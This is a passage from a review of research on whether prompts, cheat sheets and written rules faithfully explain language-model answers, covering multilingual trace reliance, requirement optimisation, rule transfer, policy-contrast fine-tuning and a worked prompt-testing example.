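Resck and colleagues also tested whether confidence connects the amount of text to reliance on the trace. If models rely on traces in Yoruba because they are less sure of the answers, then taking confidence into account should make the slope smaller. With β₁ as the slope before adding confidence to the equation and β₂ as the slope afterwards, the share that confidence accounts for is

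(β₁ − β₂) / β₁

For one-word mistakes on knowledge questions, the probability of the final answer accounted for 87% of the slope, and the logarithm of that probability accounted for 70%. But with three other measures of confidence in the final answer, the slope grew by 7% to 15%, so the result depends heavily on how confidence is measured. The researchers caution that the percentages are imprecise because confidence and the amount of text rise together across only eight languages. Confidence also rose at almost the same rate for reasoning questions, so it can't explain why the two kinds of question differ.

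Another result does not fit the hypothesis well. Across languages, lower confidence went with greater reliance on the trace (a correlation of −0.97), but within a single language there was almost no correlation (−0.01). This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern between groups disappears or reverses within them. Resck and colleagues argue that a cause acting on a whole language would produce this result. But a model can surely recall some answers more easily than others, so one would expect it to rely more on the trace for answers it finds hard to recall, even within one language.

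The confidence measure may be at fault. The models wrote their traces before answering, and the median probability of the answer was 1.00. Writing the trace may have raised that probability even when a model couldn't recall the answer beforehand. Measuring confidence on each question without a trace would better test what the model could recall.

### Other explanations for the language effect

The models produced a valid trace and answer for 97% of questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba, so the Yoruba results may come from an unusual selection of questions. The model that inserted the mistakes was told to change exactly one word, and it did so in 67% of English edits but only about half of those in Bengali and Swahili. Less precise edits could do more damage for reasons unrelated to what the answering model knows.

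Comparing knowledge questions with reasoning questions removes any problem that affects both equally. The difference between them was most robust when the researchers replaced the whole trace with dots, which doesn't require a second model to edit the trace. For one-word mistakes, however, the difference shrank from −0.17 to between −0.04 and −0.08 in three stricter analyses and was no longer significant. These analyses kept only the edits that changed a single word, only the groups with at least 30 answers, or only the two models with more complete data. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable for these small models, but its size does not seem reliable.

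The study also doesn't show that English traces are worse descriptions of what the models know. As in the magnet example, a model may ignore a mistake in its trace because its weights still contain the correct fact, which may be what it originally wrote. A trace can therefore have low contextual faithfulness and high parametric faithfulness. Running the unlearning test in several languages would show how often this happens.

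Contextual faithfulness matters more for summarised prompts, because people want to know whether the supplied text affects the answers. Resck and colleagues note a parallel with earlier evidence that supplied text helps models most with facts they have rarely memorised. If cheat sheets work the same way, their lines on familiar subjects are the least likely to have caused an answer, even one that matches them perfectly.

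## Writing and testing prompts that explain more

A developer who wants a readable prompt to explain more of what a model does could add detail to the prompt, tell the model to rely on it, add rules where the model has failed, or train the model to depend on its instructions. Earlier sections described related remedies, such as richer codebooks, demonstrations that match the definitions, and programs that apply the rules. Nearly all trials of these remedies measured accuracy, not faithfulness, so their results need careful reading.

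### Longer cheat sheets

Honda and colleagues suggest that more detailed cheat sheets might be easier to interpret. They had already tested how more detail affected accuracy by asking GPT-4.1 for a "textbook", a thorough description of the knowledge or reasoning steps needed for similar questions, without the instruction to leave out easy content. Average accuracy over the eight tasks was 88.9 with the textbooks and 90.0 with the cheat sheets. On Disambiguation QA, it was 86.0 with the textbook and 87.0 with the cheat sheet.

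Most of the difference in score between textbooks and cheat sheets comes from two tasks. On Causal Judgement, textbooks scored 66.3 and cheat sheets 70.9. On film recommendations, textbooks scored 90.0 and cheat sheets 93.7. The average difference on the other six tasks was about a tenth of a point.

These scores don't show whether the textbooks are better explanations. To test that, some people would have to read a textbook and others a cheat sheet, and then both groups would predict the model's answers. A textbook might mention that people usually meet a director at the director's office. That line wouldn't raise the score, because the model already assumes it, but it would help a reader predict the model's mistake. A textbook could also mislead readers, because the request was for a description of how to answer correctly, and the model may not answer that way.

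### Stating every requirement

Developers who write prompts by hand could likewise state every requirement, including the many that models meet without being told. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the output met each requirement. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some requirements conflicted, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict, such as one to use analogies and examples. A longer prompt can therefore describe more fully what the developer wants while being a less reliable guide to what the model does.

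Yang and colleagues then built an optimizer that chooses which requirements to include. It treats each one as a switch rᵢ, which is 1 if the requirement is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and looks for the best combination:

r* = argmax f(r), with r ∈ {0, 1}ⁿ

Here f(r) is the average rate at which the output meets all the requirements, whether or not the prompt contains them. Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, the optimizer raised Llama-3.3-70B's average by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41–45%. It dropped about half of all requirements and 77% of those about format, which models often meet by default.

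This helps accuracy but makes the prompt explain less of the output, because the optimizer can most easily delete requirements that the model would meet anyway. Yang and colleagues also recommend that developers keep testing the full list of requirements, including those not in the prompt. A developer could keep the prompt short and give readers that list with the test results, but would need to update the results for each new model version. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text without being asked.

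### A contest in writing cheat sheets

The SAIR equational-theories challenge, which closed its first stage in April 2026, tested how much a single text can add. Entrants wrote up to 10 kilobytes of advice to help a model decide whether one algebraic law implies another. The laws concern any set with one operation, written ⋆. For instance, x ⋆ y = y ⋆ x does not imply (x ⋆ y) ⋆ z = x ⋆ (y ⋆ z). Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample if x ⋆ y means the winning move, because the order of two moves doesn't matter but the grouping of three does. An implication is true only if it holds for every such set, so one counterexample disproves it.

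Cázares (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested more than 40 prompts for the challenge, mainly on the open model gpt-oss-120b. These are some of the accuracy results on one set of hard problems:

| Added text | Bytes | Problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 | 59.75% |
| Three short hints | 289 | 50 | 62% |
| Counterexamples, then a shortcut for "true" | 1,776 | 400 | 71.8% |
| The shortcut, then counterexamples | 2,252 | 400 | 79.25% |
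| A system of rules for spotting "false" | 4,306 | 50 | 64% |
| The longest table of counterexamples | 4,878 | 50 | 54% |

The longest text scored lowest, but with 50 problems the score isn't clearly different from the score with no text. Cázares attributes the gain from 71.8% to 79.25% mainly to putting the shortcut first. If that is right, a reader who understood every line of both prompts still couldn't have predicted the difference.

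On the official test, the 2,252-byte prompt scored 55.5% and the 1,776-byte prompt 65.3%. Cázares gives the official baseline as 56.3%, though the reported differences fit 59.75%. Only the shorter prompt beat either figure. The official sample apparently had just 20 problems, so chance could explain much of the reversal, but a larger comparison showed a similar pattern. Cázares had developed the rules for spotting "false" on problems where most answers were "false", and on a balanced set the rules wrongly rejected about half of the true implications.

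Cázares calls the result a "single-prompt ceiling", but the limit depends on the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 90.2% on hard problems with no added text.

### Telling the model to trust the text

Honda and colleagues' edited cheat sheet included an instruction to ignore world knowledge. The Context Compilation Architecture in *Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader instruction. The model must "TRUST THE CONTEXT" if the supplied context contradicts its prior knowledge. The prompt also forbids disclaimers and corrections from the model's own knowledge.

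The instruction is one part of a longer process. A model first turns the context into a structured record of its rules, exact terms and required format, and writes small programs to check some of the rules. It then answers with both the context and the record in its prompt, using the record as a checklist. If the programs find at least two violations, the model corrects its answer.

Qi and colleagues tested the system on CL-bench, whose tasks are built from invented, altered or obscure material. The share of tasks Kimi K2.5 solved rose from 15.4% to 21.4%. Removing the checklist lowered the result by 3.1 points, more than removing any other single part.

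The researchers didn't test the instruction to trust the context separately. The closest comparison turned off the record and everything that depends on it, leaving the general instructions and a rule for shortening very long contexts. This version solved 17.2% of tasks, 1.8 points more than ordinary prompting. The shortening rule probably contributed little, because it applied only above 200,000 characters and the median context had 20,000. But the general instructions also cover other matters, such as which of two conflicting rules takes priority, so the instruction to trust the context may account for all, some or none of the 1.8 points.

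These figures measure accuracy too. To see whether the instruction reduces fallback, researchers could run CL-bench's altered contexts with and without it.

### Finding the rules before answering

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why a checklist matters. With the full context, GPT-5.1 solved 22.55% of the CL-bench tasks in the paper's set-up. Twelve existing methods for retrieving, reorganising or checking information solved between 19.00% and 23.33%.

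The paper describes most of GPT-5.1's failures as near misses, which seems generous. The model missed exactly one criterion in only 281 of about 1,470 failed tasks, and the average failed answer missed about a third of its criteria. But in those 281 tasks, three quarters of the missed criteria concerned local requirements such as a format, a label or an order of steps. In one example, an event log must contain an exact warning phrase whenever an event number is missing. A model that notices the missing number still fails if it leaves out the phrase.

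In their own method, the model first writes a list of such obligations, which they call a contract. It then answers, checks the answer against the contract and repairs it. This raised the share of solved tasks to 28.14%. They also tested contracts without the checking and repair:

| Text added to the full context | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.55% |
| A general contract | 23.80% |
| A contract written for this task | 26.09% |
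| A contract written for another task | 19.80% |

The comparison still measures accuracy, but it gives some evidence about faithfulness because it changes the contract's content. Replacing the specific contract with a general one removed about two thirds of the benefit, (26.09 − 23.80) / (26.09 − 22.55). The fall to 19.80% shows that a wrong contract also affects the model's answers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, meaningless symbols worked almost as well as the agents' lessons.

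A reader still can't assume that the model will do everything in its contract. With the full method, the contract at least partly covered 83% of the criteria that the answers failed. Answers also met 48.7% of the criteria that the contract didn't cover, presumably by using the original context or prior knowledge. The method needs four model calls for each answer instead of one.

### Rules written after a failure

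A developer can also collect a model's mistakes and add a rule for each kind. Such a rule usually looks like general knowledge about the task, but it may only correct errors specific to that model. In *Robust Failure, Conservative Repair*, Ren, Liu and Tan (2026) refined cheat sheets using one model's errors and gave them to four other models. On five reasoning tasks, all four were 1.0 to 3.7 points less accurate than with the original sheets.

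Their explanation uses three quantities. Among the questions to which a rule applies, π is the share the model previously got wrong. The rule corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability r. It raises accuracy only if

π > r / (f + r)

Suppose a rule applies to 100 questions, corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils a tenth of the right ones. A model that got 30 of the questions wrong gains 15 correct answers and loses 7. A model that got only 10 wrong gains 5 and loses 9. The rule corrects the same share of both models' errors, but it raises the first model's score by 8 and lowers the second's by 4.

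"If in doubt, answer 'ambiguous'" is a rule of this kind. Although it is worded as advice about pronouns, it helps only a model that chooses a person too readily. In a real example from the algebra contest, gpt-oss-120b without added text recognised 82.6% of the true implications but only 38.0% of the false ones, so rules for spotting "false" pushed it in a useful direction. Llama 3.3 70B already leaned towards "false" with the short hints, and it answered "false" to every problem when Cázares gave it the 4,306-byte rule system.

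Ren and colleagues add a rule to the prompt only after testing it. They write candidate rules from 60% of the training examples, using errors that the first model shares with at least one of two smaller models. They use errors that only the first model makes as examples of when not to apply the rule. Each rule includes conditions for using it and a final check. They then test the candidates on the other 40% of examples and accept one only if a cautious estimate of its benefit outweighs cautious estimates of its harm. In the main experiment, they also required that a rule turn no correct answers into wrong ones. A program adds an accepted rule to the prompt only when a question contains certain keywords.

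On 400 questions, accuracy rose from 68.50% to 71.25%, with 11 answers corrected and no correct answers lost. However, the researchers had adjusted the keywords using those questions, and they present this as a development result. On 295 new questions, at least one rule applied to 16. The rules corrected four answers, which raised accuracy from 66.10% to 67.46%.

When they gave the rules to four models, Mistral 7B gained 4.00 points and Qwen2.5 7B gained 2.75, but errors from these two smaller models had helped select the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.75 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 0.50, and neither change was clearly different from zero. These results are weak evidence that the rules contain general knowledge.

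Ren and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, but their system helps readers see that the rules can't explain most of the answers, because rules applied to at most 39 of the 400 questions. The triggers are less helpful. For pronouns, the program looked for "needed one" or "told that", which few people would consider a reason to apply a rule about ambiguity.

Rules derived from failures can transfer better than this. In *RIMRULE*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived rules for using software tools from the mistakes of Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o. When they gave the rules to other models, accuracy rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, though some gains were small. The exception was GPT-4o with Llama's rules on one benchmark, where accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.4%. One rule, derived from an agent that searched for a complicated family relationship all at once, was to work out the relatives one step at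 a time. Several models could plausibly need that advice, especially with unfamiliar tools.

Gao and colleagues keep a rule only if the failures it corrects justify its length, which they judge by the sum of rule length and data length described earlier. Their trials measured accuracy but not faithfulness.

### Training on policies that contradict each other

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of the text, fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to decide whether a message breaks a written content policy. Training on a single policy could have the same problem as fine-tuning on an ordinary codebook, which raised accuracy but brought little or no improvement in how well the model followed the definitions.

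Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore paired the same messages with policies that contradict one another. For each subject, such as hate speech or drug sales, they wrote five policies ranging from permissive to strict, and for some subjects they also made small changes to each policy. For instance, an insult aimed at left-handed people might break a policy that lists them as a protected group but be acceptable if the list omits them. A model that relies on a general sense of what is offensive will get one of those cases wrong.

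The training works only if the policies are clear. If a policy is vague, such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups", the model could still rely on what people usually find offensive. To find unclear wording, the researchers had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning. They labelled messages under both versions, read the cases where the labels differed, and revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. This check is useful for any summarised prompt, but it measures consistency, not faithfulness, since both wordings can omit the same information.

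The researchers tested the model on messages and policy versions they had left out of training. Its F1 was 91% for hate speech (GPT-4o scored 87%), 90% for toxic speech (GPT-4o, 75%) and 73% for harassment (GPT-4o, 30%). Both models scored 84% on a public hate-speech test.

Because the correct label depends on the policy, these figures are better evidence that the model reads the policy than most accuracy scores are. A model can still label some messages correctly without reading it, such as a threat that every policy bans. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report separate results for messages whose label changes between policies, and they don't compare their model with one trained on consistent policies. The idea is sound, but it isn't clear how much of the result comes from training on contradictory policies.

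### Testing one small prompt

A developer can test how well a particular prompt explains a model's answers without a large study. Suppose a railway's lost-property office uses this prompt:

> Label each item VALUABLE or ORDINARY.
> 1. Phones and jewellery are VALUABLE.
> 2. Umbrellas are VALUABLE.
> 3. Food is ORDINARY.

The office tests the prompt on 100 items. It first runs the prompt twice to see how many labels change by chance. In this invented example, only one does. The middle columns below show how many labels change in three of the tests, and the last two columns show how many labels a person predicts correctly.

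| Items | Number | Without rules | Scrambled rules | Neutral labels | Predicted without rules | Predicted with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and jewellery | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Umbrellas | 20 | 18 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Food | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Everything else | 40 | 3 | 4 | 17 | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 21 | 22 | 19 | 70 | 86 |

1. List the cases that the text doesn't decide. Someone goes through the items using only the rules and finds 40 that they don't cover, including keys, coats and a diary. The model must be using something else to label these.

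2. Run the model without the rules. The office keeps the first line so that the task stays the same. Eighteen umbrellas change from VALUABLE to ORDINARY, so the umbrella rule clearly matters.

3. Scramble the text. The office replaces the rules with three sentences of similar length about opening hours. Nearly the same labels change as in the previous test, so the effect comes from what the rules say and not from the presence of extra text.

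4. Reverse one rule. Phones and jewellery kept their labels in both tests, so the office changes the first rule to "ORDINARY" to see whether the model uses it. The labels of 24 items change, but six gold rings stay VALUABLE. The model can follow the rule against its own expectations in most cases, though it may have taken the reversal for a mistake when it labelled the rings.

5. Replace the telling label names. VALUABLE becomes GROUP 1 and ORDINARY becomes GROUP 2 throughout the prompt, including the rules. Seventeen of the 40 undecided items change groups, so the usual meaning of "valuable" was probably influencing them. Two broken umbrellas, which the model had labelled ORDINARY despite the rule, now join the other umbrellas in GROUP 1.

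6. Ask an outsider to predict the answers. The office asks a person and not another language model. The person predicts 70 of the original labels from the first line alone and 86 with the rules. The rules therefore close 16/30, or 53%, of the gap. Twelve of the 14 remaining mistakes are on items that the rules don't cover.

7. Add a rule or mark the gap. Seven of the 12 mistakes involve keys, which the model labelled ORDINARY and the person expected to be VALUABLE. The office decides which it wants and adds a rule. The other five have nothing in common, so it adds "For anything else, use your own judgement" to show readers where the rules stop. It then tests the new prompt on different items, since it wrote the additions after seeing these.

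Steps 1 to 6 take six runs of 100 items, or 600 model calls. If the office also reverses the other two rules, that adds 200 calls. At 20 seconds per prediction, the outsider needs a little over an hour. The additions make every future request about a dozen words longer.

The number of calls needed for testing grows quickly with longer prompts. Reversing each rule in a 40-rule cheat sheet would take 4,000 calls for 100 questions, so a developer would probably test only the rules that seem important or doubtful. Ren and colleagues' automatic procedure for finding and testing rules took 35,000 to 45,000 calls. Developers also need to repeat at least some of the tests for each new model version. Every extra instruction can make the model less likely to follow the others, so information that only readers need can go in a note beside the prompt.
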